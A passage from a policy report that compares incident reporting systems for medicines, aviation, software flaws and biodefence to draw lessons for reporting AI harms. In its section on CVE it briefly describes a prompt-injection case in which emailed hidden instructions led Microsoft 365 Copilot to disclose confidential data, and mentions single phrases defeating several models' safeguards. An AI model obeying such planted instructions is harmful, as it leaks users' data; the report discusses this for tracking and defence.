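Moving everything to a central agency would still require trusting that agency. Blumenthal and Clark expected governments to be among the outside parties that interfere with communications, and an agency may ignore a report that embarrasses a minister or an important supplier. Sending a copy to a second body, such as an independent reviewer or a legislature's auditor, would make the report harder to ignore. It would also increase the risk of leaks, so a report about a dangerous capability might need a version without the technical details.

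#### Identity and accountability from the start

The history of email suggests that an incident system should deal with identity early. An employee may report only if they can remain anonymous, while an investigator needs to know exactly which model was involved. "Tussle in Cyberspace" would recommend recording the two identities separately because they involve different interests. A form could require the best available identifier for the model and leave the reporter's name optional.

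Separating the identifier from any decision about blame would also help. If listing a model on a report counted as an admission of fault, companies would dispute the identifier as they disputed domain names. They would have less reason to dispute a neutral record that a certain version was running, though lawyers may still use it as evidence.

Adding such requirements at the beginning has a real drawback. The Internet grew partly because joining it was easy, and requiring verified identity in the 1970s might have kept people out. The early network could manage without this because universities already knew and supervised its users. AI oversight has no comparable group of trusted participants, so there is less reason to postpone accountability. The requirements can still fall mainly on developers, who are few and have lawyers, and much less on a parent reporting harm to a child.

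#### Keeping the common layer changeable

A common reporting format could become hard to change, as TCP did. Companies, hospitals and agencies would write software built for certain fields, and some of it would reject a report with an unfamiliar one. Honda and colleagues advise middlebox makers to remove any new field they cannot allow and let the rest of the message through. An agency's software should at least accept the rest of the report, and preferably keep the unknown field for a person to read.

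The unusable options in the Internet Protocol show that reserving space for future fields is not enough. People also have to use the space regularly, or the equipment around it will stop accepting it. Google's Chrome browser puts meaningless values into some of its opening messages so that engineers quickly notice any server that rejects an unfamiliar value. An oversight agency could send harmless test reports with new fields for the same reason.

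Some changes still require everyone to switch together. The US Defense Department ordered its network to adopt TCP/IP on 1 January 1983, and its users had to comply. David contrasts this with the move to longer Internet addresses, which had stalled by 2001 because few users thought the benefit justified the trouble and no authority could compel them. Growth also made coordination harder, as the network went from 213 host computers in August 1981 to 159,000 in October 1989 and more than 100 million by 2001.

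AI oversight has an advantage here, since a legislature can give an agency the power to set a date for switching to a new format. That power is easiest to use while few organisations depend on the old format. But it covers only one country, so governments that share a format would need to agree on who may change it.

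## Reporting systems for medicines, aviation and software flaws

Doctors, pilots and security researchers have for decades used systems that accept reports of problems nobody listed beforehand. The history of these systems shows what general-purpose reporting can find and what else it needs. The table outlines three of them.

| System | What people report | Who reads the reports | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
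| Yellow Card scheme (UK) | A suspicion that a medicine harmed someone | The medicines regulator | The same regulator |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (US) | A mistake or hazard in the air or on the ground | Specialists working for NASA | The aviation regulator, airports and airlines |
| Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (worldwide) | A security flaw in a product | Companies and other bodies that issue identifiers | The product's maker and its users |

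### Medicines and the Yellow Card scheme

Thalidomide went on sale as a sedative in West Germany in 1956 and in Britain in April 1958. Its manufacturer also promoted it for morning sickness. The first reports of babies born with malformed limbs came from Germany in 1959, but the manufacturer strongly denied any connection, and the drug stayed on sale in both countries until late 1961. It harmed an estimated 10,000 children worldwide, more than 500 of them in Britain. Britain had no formal system for monitoring the safety of medicines at the time, according to *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (2004), by a committee chaired by Jeremy Metters.

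In 1964 Sir Derrick Dunlop, chairman of the new Committee on Safety of Drugs, wrote to the country's doctors and dentists. He asked them to report any suspicion that a medicine had harmed a patient, without waiting for proof. The committee would keep the reports confidential and would never use them for discipline or for enquiries about the cost of prescriptions.

Reports of adverse reactions to medicines are necessary because trials are too small to detect rare reactions reliably. Companies may have tested a new medicine on as few as 1,500 patients before it goes on sale. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, the chance that it appears even once in a trial of that size is about 14 per cent.

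The Metters review lists harms that the scheme helped to identify. In 1995, for example, Yellow Cards led to better warnings that quinolone antibiotics can inflame or rupture tendons. Few people testing a treatment for infections would think to look for a torn tendon. In 1998, reports of sudden cardiac death led to the withdrawal of sertindole, an antipsychotic drug. The drug returned in 2002 with stronger warnings, so a regulator that acts on suspicions also needs a way to revise its decisions.

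The scheme has expanded without changing its basic form. Pharmacists, coroners and nurses joined the doctors and dentists, and Testing Treatments notes that patients and carers have been able to report since 2005. The scheme also came to cover e-cigarettes, which did not exist in 1964. According to Independent Nurse's *When was the last time you completed an adverse drug reaction*, it accepted safety concerns about them by 2015, when the regulator received nearly 40,000 reports of suspected drug reactions.

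American drug reporting also developed after disasters. In 1937 an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to provide evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. Amendments in 1962 made companies report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) describes the modern database, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, as a way to monitor risks without specifying them beforehand. Manufacturers must report to it, health workers and consumers can report voluntarily, and anyone can search it.

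### How reports become a signal

A safety signal is a pattern that justifies further investigation. Regulators can look for one using disproportionality analysis, in which they check whether a particular reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, compared with reports about other drugs. They compare reports because they can't calculate how often a drug causes a reaction. They don't know how many reactions went unreported or exactly how many people took the drug.

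Suppose a regulator has the following reports (the figures are invented).

| | Reports of liver failure | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |

The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second:

(20 / 200) ÷ (1,000 / 100,000) = 10.

If the new drug's reports resembled those for other drugs, about two of the 200 would mention liver failure. Twenty reports are a good reason to look more closely, but they don't mean that the drug multiplies the risk of liver failure by ten. Perhaps doctors prescribe it mainly to people whose livers are already diseased, or a newspaper article has prompted them to report this reaction.

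In a 2001 paper, Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis tested the method on 15 newly marketed drugs in the Yellow Card database. They counted a signal if the ratio was at least 2, there were at least three reports, and a statistical test suggested that the pattern was not due to chance. The method produced 481 signals. About 70 per cent were reactions that doctors already recognised, 13 per cent probably came from the patients' underlying diseases, and 17 per cent, or roughly 80 signals, needed further evaluation. The calculation reduced a very large collection of reports to a manageable list, which specialists still had to assess.

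The method can also miss a real danger. Suppose one of the other drugs is well known to damage the liver and adds 9,000 reports of liver failure to the comparison group. Liver failure's share of the group's reports rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and the new drug's ratio falls from 10 to 1.1. If analysts notice the problem, they can correct for it by leaving that drug out.

Errors in the reports cause more trouble. OpenVigil, a free program for analysing American drug reports, once failed to recognise the brand name "sudafed 12 hour" and so missed about 1,766 records. Its documentation also warns of implausible reports, such as one in which a weight-loss drug apparently caused influenza. It advises health professionals to read the individual cases before anyone relies on the statistics.

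#### How much goes unreported

Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in "Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions" (2006). In the median study, 94 per cent of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent. Forty reports might therefore represent about 670 reactions at the median rate, or roughly 220 to 2,000 across that range.

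Regulators can still detect a signal when most reactions go unreported. If doctors report 6 per cent of every kind of reaction to every drug, all the numbers in the example shrink by the same proportion and the ratio is still 10. But the signal takes longer to appear, because about 50 patients must suffer the reaction before the regulator can expect three reports. The ratio becomes misleading if some reactions are much more likely than others to be reported, as often happens with new drugs.

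The Metters review rejected compulsory reporting for doctors because legal compulsion had not raised reporting rates in other countries. Feedback worked better; regional centres that told doctors what happened to their reports received more of them. Drug companies already had a legal duty to report, which is easier to enforce against a few firms with safety departments than against every doctor who might have noticed something odd.

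### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 struck a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

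The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975 but soon saw that pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. In *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the pilots' association AOPA quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had relevant expertise but no power to punish pilots, to receive and analyse the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, funded by the FAA.

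Anyone involved in aviation can send in an account in their own words. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

1. Two analysts read the report within five working days. The staff includes experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics.
2. If the danger seems urgent, they send an alert, without names, to whoever can correct it.
3. They combine reports about the same event and choose some for detailed analysis. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify what happened.
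4. They remove identifying details and return the strip with the reporter's name, which serves as proof of having reported.
5. They add the finished record to a public database and destroy the original.

The reporter also receives limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was accidental and the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. It also excludes anyone the FAA found to have broken a rule in the previous five years, so a pilot cannot rely on it repeatedly. These limits make the protection easier to defend, since it applies to honest mistakes that did no serious harm.

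NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in 2023, or about 8,800 a month. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the usual intake at more than 10,000 a month and the total at over 2.3 million. The system's staff have sent more than 8,150 alerts. In February 2026, they received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports.

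Many of the problems are small and specific. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted cross that marked a closed area and was hard to see in bad weather. After another alert, the FAA found that two charts showed aircraft circling a navigation beacon in different directions. A reporting form is unlikely to have a box for either problem, but a pilot can describe either one in a sentence.

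NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents its Aviation Safety Reporting System has prevented. The number of reports does not measure how dangerous flying is, because it also depends on the amount of air traffic. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. To protect confidentiality, staff destroy the original reports, so investigators cannot go back to them afterwards.

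### The warnings before the Potomac collision

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the earlier warnings in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (NTSB, 2026).

The Aviation Safety Reporting System contained 33 reports of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport from 1988 to 2024, fewer than one a year. In the most recent, from April 2024, an airline pilot described a collision alert caused by a helicopter about 300 feet below. Air traffic control had given no warning. The pilot suggested keeping aeroplanes and helicopters further apart.

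Aircraft position data showed many more encounters. Between October 2021 and December 2024, a commercial aeroplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those encounters, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 33 reports, and some of the encounters may have been routine, with one pilot watching the other aircraft. But nobody could have learned from the reports how common the encounters were.

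The reports did contain information that the position data lacked. Pilots and controllers described crowded radio channels, helicopters flying above their permitted height, and one controller doing two jobs at once. An open system can suggest what is going wrong and why. Once people know what to look for, a measurement designed for that problem can show how often it happens.

In this case the two kinds of evidence were not combined in time. Warnings were spread across at least four civilian reporting systems, with different owners and access rules. Controllers had to report certain events to the FAA. From 2013 to 2024 they filed 172,518 such reports about the airspace around the airport, of which only 90 described close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes. The FAA had no standard way to define and track close encounters, and it did not routinely combine the position data for analysis.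 The Army's near-miss system contained no reports of events near the airport.

Even so, local air traffic control staff and helicopter operators had noticed the danger and made recommendations, but the FAA failed to act on them, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The NTSB included this failure in the probable cause of the accident, along with the position of the helicopter route and the failure to review it regularly. Pilots trust NASA's analysts because they are independent of the FAA. But that independence also means that after sending an alert, the analysts must rely on the FAA to make changes such as moving a helicopter route.

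### A shared name for software flaws

In the 1990s, companies that sold security tools used different names for the same software flaws, so a customer with two tools could not easily tell whether the tools had found one flaw or two. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) solved this with a public list that gives each disclosed flaw a unique identifier. MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, has run the list since 1999. It began with 321 entries and now has more than 300,000, according to *CVE* (Rijo, 2026).

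To get a flaw onto the list, a researcher usually starts by telling the product's maker, which may be one of the organisations allowed to issue identifiers. The maker reserves an identifier, prepares a fix and publishes a record with a short description, the affected product and a link to further information. Other people can then attach their own work to the same identifier. The flaw gets a severity score from 0 to 10, security companies write tests for it, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a separate list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

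This common layer is nearly minimal, like the Internet Protocol. Its main advantage is that people who disagree about a flaw can still call it by the same name. In 2014 a flaw called Heartbleed let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from the memory of a large share of the world's secure websites. The standard severity formula gave Heartbleed only 5 out of 10 because it counted the loss of secrecy as partial. Security teams could ignore the score and still use the identifier, CVE-2014-0160, to find out which of their computers needed repair.

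Even the format of an identifier contains assumptions about the future. Until 2014, each software flaw's identifier ended in a four-digit number, which allowed at most 9,999 flaws a year. MITRE had to lengthen the numbers and persuade the makers of security software to accept them. The change came in time, and some identifiers issued in 2026 end in six-digit numbers.

#### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

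Most of the added analysis came from the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It gave almost every entry a severity score, a weakness type and a machine-readable list of affected products. Many companies built their scanning software around this information. In February 2024 NIST abruptly slowed its analysis. By 19 May, it had not analysed 11,885 (93 per cent) of the 12,720 flaws that had entered the database since the slowdown, according to the security company VulnCheck.

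NIST hired a contractor and recovered its earlier speed, but submissions had risen by 32 per cent in 2024, so the backlog continued to grow. It analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, more than in any previous year. In April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every flaw. It now prioritises flaws that attackers are already using, as well as flaws in software that the federal government uses and in certain kinds of critical software.

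The separation between the layers limited the damage. Identifiers continued to appear, and CISA and private companies began to supply some of the missing analysis. But customers now had to combine several sources or pay for a commercial one. In todb (2026), *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management*, a writer for the security company runZero compares the resulting lists and formats to alphabet soup.

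#### The funding scare of April 2025

In April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract for the identifier programme was about to expire and that the government might not renew it. At the last minute, CISA extended the contract for 11 months. The Record reports that the contract was worth $57.8 million and paid for the programme's website and about a dozen analysts.

The scare prompted several alternatives to CVE. Members of the CVE board announced a new foundation to take over the programme, with CISA as one contributor among several. The European Union opened its own vulnerability database, and a group in Luxembourg launched a decentralised way to issue identifiers. They offer some protection against another failure by the US government. But if they give different names to the same flaws, they will bring back the problem that CVE was created to solve.

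The immediate danger to the CVE programme's funding has passed. According to sources cited in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026), CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract, and the programme appears to have moved from optional spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. A summary on daily.dev adds that even board members do not know the contract's terms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* also criticises the secrecy of the annual budget, and proposes that governments, companies and civil society share control of a successor.

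#### The load in 2026

More than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). This is more than twice the total for 2025 and averages over 300 a day. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, which has made flaws much easier to find. At its 2025 pace, NIST would need well over two years to analyse them all.

Most flaws do not need urgent attention. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, which would be around 1,400 of the 100,000. Those are hard to identify early, and a severity score is a poor guide because it describes how much damage a flaw could do, not how likely anyone is to use it. Abdullahi recommends also considering evidence of attacks, whether the affected computer is exposed, and how much the business depends on it.

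The count can also rise without software getting worse. In February 2024 the developers of Linux began issuing their own identifiers and, as a precaution, giving one to almost any correction that might affect security. They published thousands in the first year. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* therefore breaks the figures down by reporting organisation.

CISA has responded by focusing more on the quality of each record. In September 2026 it published a framework with four dimensions of quality (gHale, 2026, *Change on Horizon for CVE Program*). NIST has asked for advice on using AI to modernise its database. The government also plans a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which would use AI to coordinate work on software flaws. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much,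 though the project might help organisations decide what to repair first.

#### How well AI flaws fit

CVE works well for ordinary security flaws in AI products. In 2025, for example, researchers found that an attacker could email hidden instructions to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot and make the AI assistant disclose confidential data. The flaw was listed as CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers.

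Other AI problems are harder to describe in this format. The programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm may not meet this definition, because there is no attacker and no stolen data. If one phrase defeats the safeguards of ten models from six companies, it is unclear whether that is one flaw or ten.

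It can also be hard to say when a model has been repaired. Conventional software usually has an affected version and a corrected one, but a harmful request might succeed in 30 of 100 attempts before a model is retrained and in 5 of 100 afterwards. Calling the model "fixed" would be misleading, so the record needs to include a success rate and a description of the test. Some developers also change a hosted model without giving the new version a public name.

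These gaps matter because, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out, abilities discovered after a model's release may create types of incident nobody anticipated. A wider AI incident list could use CVE's permanent identifiers and short descriptions without adopting its definition of a flaw.

### Narrow duties and broad invitations

Gailmard and colleagues draw on such systems to propose one for AI. They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems, including those for drugs, aviation and software flaws. Their main recommendation is that the law should at first require reports of only a narrow set of severe events, while a voluntary channel accepts reports of less serious harms from users and anyone else. They argue that too broad a duty would discourage people from taking part and overwhelm an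 agency with poor reports.

Mandatory reporting can be narrow without being tailored to one threat. A rule requiring developers to report any death involving their model covers few events but many possible causes, including ones nobody has imagined. The FDA similarly classifies events by how serious they are and whether they were expected. Gailmard and colleagues suggest starting with failures of safety-critical systems, malicious behaviour that emerges in a model, and security breaches. The last two reflect some guesses about where danger will come from.

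Their evidence for starting small is mixed. They cite the FDA's Sentinel programme, which began with a limited set of events and expanded later. But Sentinel searches insurance and hospital records for particular problems, so it does not show how people respond to a legal duty to report. The 172,518 mandatory reports from controllers around Reagan National are better evidence of what an agency may face when the duty to report is broad and the agency has limited capacity to analyse the reports.

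A duty to report only severe events would have missed the United flight that narrowly avoided the mountain in 1974, because nobody was hurt. The voluntary channel has to catch such cases, and people will use it only if reporting is safe. Gailmard and colleagues propose protecting organisations from punitive enforcement if they report promptly and openly and have not been wilfully negligent. This protection could be worth far more to an AI company than a waiver is to a pilot. One way to limit it is to follow the aviation rule and exclude events that caused serious harm, which the company would have to report anyway.

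The proposal could also improve on drug reporting because the use of an AI system can be easier to measure. Gailmard and colleagues warn that investigators can learn little about the size of a risk from reports unless they know how widely people use the system. Regulators rarely know this for medicines, but a company that hosts its own model can count conversations. If one model prompts 20 reports in 10 million conversations and another prompts 10 in 1 million, the second has five times the reporting rate. Investigators would not have such figures for models that people download and run themselves.

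A reporting system also needs people to read the reports. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the early Internet. The US government responded by funding a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that still helps software makers deal with flaws. Gailmard and colleagues see the centre as a model for AI, because universities can supply expertise that agencies lack. In medicine, the RADAR partnership between academics and regulators found reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and ordinary reporting had missed.

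Existing agencies would act on most of the reports. A central office could receive AI reports and pass those about medical devices to the FDA, for example, and those about cars to the road safety regulator. This would avoid duplicating expertise and send each report to a body that can order a recall. But it would also spread the evidence across several agencies, as happened before the Potomac collision. The central office would therefore need to keep a copy of every report, record which model was involved, and assign staff to look for the same fault in hospitals, cars and banks.

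## Biological detection and emergency planning after 2001

For more than twenty years, the United States has used both a tailored system and a general-purpose one against biological attack. BioWatch tests the air in large cities for a short list of germs, while the Epidemic Intelligence Service sends doctors and scientists to investigate outbreaks of any disease. After September 2001, US emergency planners also had to divide their effort between terrorism and all other emergencies.

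### BioWatch and its short list

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people, five of whom died. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched BioWatch in 2003, using equipment adapted from other air monitoring work. The programme had collectors in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days of the president's announcement, according to *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. BioWatch was designed for a specific threat, someone releasing enough germs into the air to cause at least 10,000 casualties.

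The system works as follows:

1. A collector draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours.
2. A worker takes the filter to a laboratory, which can take four hours.
3. Laboratory staff run one test for each germ on the list. They use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect.
4. If a test is positive, they look for other stretches of the same germ's DNA. A second positive result counts as an alarm.
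5. Local officials decide whether the public is in danger and what to do.

The result arrives 12 to 36 hours after the collector catches the germ. For anthrax, that could be early enough to save many lives, because people often feel well for several days after inhaling the spores and antibiotics work much better before symptoms begin. In 2015 the system had about 600 collectors and cost nearly $87 million a year.

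BioWatch produced 149 alarms from 2003 to 2014, and none came from an attack. Most came from a harmless relative of the bacterium that causes tularaemia, a rare and sometimes fatal disease. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to measure how common such relatives were in city air.

The tests were still quite accurate. Six hundred collectors produce about 219,000 filters a year, so 12 alarms a year is roughly one for every 18,000 filters. But if a detectable attack happened once a century, officials would face more than 1,200 false alarms for each real one. DHS adopted stricter criteria and better tests in 2011 and 2012, and the system had no more alarms through 2014. Stricter criteria can also make a test more likely to miss a real germ. In *Saving Sisyphus* (2021), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former officials and politicians, still complained of frequent false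 positives.

#### What BioWatch cannot detect

According to the National Academies' *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011), BioWatch can give an earlier warning than doctors only if the attack happens in a city with air collectors, the cloud passes one of them, and the germ is one that BioWatch tests for. If each condition had an independent 60 per cent chance (an invented figure), all three would hold in about 22 per cent of attacks. Anthrax letters like those of 2001 might never release enough spores outdoors to reach a collector.

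The list also fell behind DHS's own threat assessment. In 2017 the department identified 14 biological agents as threats, but BioWatch could detect only six of them, according to *Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch* (2021), an audit by the department's inspector general. BioWatch covered 22 of the 50 states. The auditors also found 906 occasions in 2018 and 2019 when a collector took no sample because it had lost power, sometimes after someone had unplugged it. DHS had stopped organising full-scale exercises, although these had revealed laboratories without backup staff and officials left out of important meetings.

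Even against the listed germs, nobody knows how well BioWatch works. DHS cannot test it by releasing anthrax over a city, so it relied on laboratory chambers, harmless substitutes and computer models. GAO found that DHS had never specified how well the equipment must perform to detect an attack that would cause 10,000 casualties. Without that standard, the test results could not show whether the system was good enough. A government buying tests for AI-assisted biological attacks could avoid this problem by deciding beforehand which dangerous abilities the tests must detect and how often they may miss them.

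#### Three attempts to replace it

DHS has tried repeatedly to improve or replace BioWatch. The table draws mainly on GAO's *Biodefense* (2021).

| Programme | Intended improvement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 3 | An automatic laboratory in a box, with results in six hours or less | Cancelled in April 2014 because the benefits did not justify the cost |
| Biodetection Technology Enhancement | Smaller improvements using existing technology | Cancelled in September 2018 for lack of a cost-effective option |
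| Biological Detection for the 21st Century | Sensors and machine learning to flag unusual particles in the air | Begun in 2019, later paused |

Generation 3 alone was a $5.8 billion programme, according to Federal News Network. The last programme was closer to a general-purpose detector, but pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce signals like those of a dangerous germ. DHS hoped software could learn to recognise normal city air, which nobody had done for this purpose. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports that the department paused the work until it had assessed its capabilities.

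The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense recommended in 2015 that DHS shut BioWatch down unless better technology could replace it. Congress did not want to close it before a replacement was ready, so DHS kept paying for it. Adner and Levinthal described the same problem in companies, where projects survive because nobody can prove they will never succeed. In 2026 Congress broke up the DHS office that had run BioWatch and moved its $84 million Biological Support Program to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*. DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*, a funding notice from April, still describes 24-hour filters and PCR tests in more than 30 metropolitan areas.

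Defenders of the programme credit it with bringing local officials together. An opinion article in The Hill quotes Seattle officials as saying that BioWatch committees were the only place where the city's health and safety leaders met regularly, and credits that group with first detecting COVID-19 in the United States. The working relationships may well have helped, but the first confirmed American patient was a traveller who went to a clinic near Seattle after seeing public warnings about the virus, so the discovery depended on ordinary medicine. Holding the meetings without running the air collectors would also have cost much less.

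The National Academies judged that BioWatch and ordinary disease surveillance complement each other, and that ordinary surveillance is "broader and more flexible". They also found too little data to measure the overall cost or effectiveness of ordinary surveillance. BioWatch's weaknesses therefore do not prove that spending its roughly $80 million a year elsewhere would have saved more lives.

### The Epidemic Intelligence Service

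Fear of biological attack also helped create the Epidemic Intelligence Service. Alexander Langmuir, chief epidemiologist at what is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), founded it in 1951, during the Korean War. Kelsey's academic history of the service, *Bright, Aggressive, and Abrasive*, stresses Langmuir's concern about "germ warfare". But the first officers also had to guard against ordinary diseases and watch for new ones, according to Yesterday's America's *The Centers for Disease Control & Prevention (CDC)*. The first class of 22 doctors and a sanitary engineer promised to go wherever they were needed for two years.

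The two jobs need much the same skills, because a secret attack and a natural outbreak both begin with sick people and no known cause. Investigators confirm that the illness is real, decide which symptoms count as a case, and look for more cases. They then record when and where people fell ill and compare the patients with similar people who stayed well. Suppose that 30 of the 300 hotel guests who spent time in the lobby fell ill (10 per cent), but only 5 of the 500 other guests did (1 per cent). Investigators should then examine the lobby, even if they do not know what the disease is.

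CDC's *Timeline* records that in 1955 the service's officers led the effort to trace 260 polio cases to vaccine made by Cutter Laboratories in California. Some of the company's vaccine contained live virus. Many of the first patients had recently received it, and their paralysis often began in the injected arm. Most of the 260 were unvaccinated and had caught the virus, directly or indirectly, from vaccinated children. Because the investigators could link the cases to one manufacturer, the government did not have to abandon polio vaccination altogether. The officers had trained partly to detect an enemy attack, but in this case they found a fault in a vaccine the government had just licensed.

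The second case involved an unknown disease. In July 1976, people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia began to fall ill with severe pneumonia. The outbreak caused 221 cases and 34 deaths. CDC's team, which included officers from the service, found that the patients had spent more time in the lobby of the main convention hotel than other guests had, and that their families at home generally stayed well. These findings suggested that people were catching the disease from the hotel's air and not from each other. About six months after the convention, a CDC laboratory identified the cause as a previously unknown bacterium, now called *Legionella*, which a test for listed germs would have missed.

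The service also investigated the 2001 anthrax letters, the kind of attack its founder had worried about fifty years earlier. Tailored preparation helped there too. A Florida doctor suspected anthrax in the first patient to be diagnosed, and a state laboratory could confirm it quickly because CDC had trained the laboratory's staff to test for likely biological weapons.

The general-purpose approach has a serious drawback, which is that work usually begins only after people are ill. Like medicine safety reporting, it also depends on doctors noticing something odd. In a large anthrax attack, a working detector in the right place could give officials several more days to hand out antibiotics. For an AI system with an unknown fault, however, the investigators' method would be useful immediately. Before anyone understood the cause, they could compare hospitals where a model gave dangerous advice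 with hospitals where the same model worked well, and look for the difference.

### Emergency planning and Hurricane Katrina

Emergency managers already had a general-purpose method before 2001. FEMA, founded in 1979, brought together federal work on natural disasters and civil defence against nuclear attack. In the 1980s it promoted all-hazards planning, which starts from tasks that most disasters require, such as warning people, evacuating them and providing shelter. Planners write one procedure for each task and add annexes tailored to particular hazards. A flood and a chemical leak may then share an evacuation procedure, while only the leak needs an annex on decontamination.

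After 2001, federal emergency planning shifted towards terrorism. FEMA lost its independence in 2003, when it became part of the new DHS. Of the 15 scenarios the department developed for national planning, 12 were terrorist attacks and the others were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. In July 2005, GAO reported that almost three-quarters of the department's grant money for first responders that year went to programmes with an explicit focus on terrorism. It also found that most of the abilities first responders needed would be useful in both attacks and natural disasters.

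Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast the following month. Floodwalls failed in New Orleans, most of the city flooded, and more than 1,300 people died across the region. Thousands waited for days without enough food, water or medical care.

Official inquiries gave the terrorism focus only part of the blame for the poor response to Hurricane Katrina. The DHS inspector general concluded in 2006 that preparation for terrorism had overshadowed preparation for natural hazards. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a House committee's report, described warnings from emergency managers that FEMA had lost experienced staff, that its response teams were not ready, and that moving preparedness work elsewhere in the department had weakened it. A Senate committee listed four main causes: officials neglected long-standing warnings, they made poor decisions just before and after the storm, the systems they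 relied on failed, and leadership was weak at every level of government. New Orleans did not order everyone to leave until the day before the hurricane arrived. Engineers later found that some floodwalls had failed at water levels below those they were supposed to withstand, which no change in FEMA's priorities in 2003 would have corrected.

Officials had also foreseen a disaster like Katrina. In July 2004 FEMA paid for an exercise in which an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, flooded New Orleans. The resulting plans were unfinished when Katrina came, partly because money for follow-up work was short. The threat model was good, but much of the response did not exist yet. In the real options example, this belongs in *q*, the chance that a government has a warning and still cannot act in time.

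Congress responded with the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006. It returned most preparedness work to FEMA, kept the department from moving the agency's functions again, and required FEMA's head to have experience in emergency management. It also directed FEMA to prepare for natural disasters, terrorism and other man-made disasters together.

The restored system covered every kind of hazard, but it tacitly assumed that each disaster would be local. States help each other by sending staff and supplies to wherever disaster strikes, which works if most states are unaffected. In spring 2020, all 50 states were under a major disaster declaration at once because of COVID-19, and they competed for the same masks and ventilators.

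### How MERS research helped with COVID-19

Tailored preparation helped in the design of COVID-19 vaccines. Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadly disease first identified in 2012, is caused by a coronavirus. Like related viruses, it enters human cells using a spike protein on its surface. The spike changes shape during entry, but the most useful antibodies generally recognise its original shape, so a vaccine works better if the spike keeps that shape.

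In 2017, a team that included scientists from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported a way to do this. They replaced two of the amino acids in the MERS spike with proline, a stiff amino acid that keeps the protein from unfolding. Mice given the altered spike produced more antibodies that could block the virus.

Chinese scientists released the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020. Researchers found the matching place in its spike protein and made the same kind of change. NIH and Moderna had settled on a vaccine design by 13 January, and the first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March. In its main trial, it prevented about 94 per cent of symptomatic cases.

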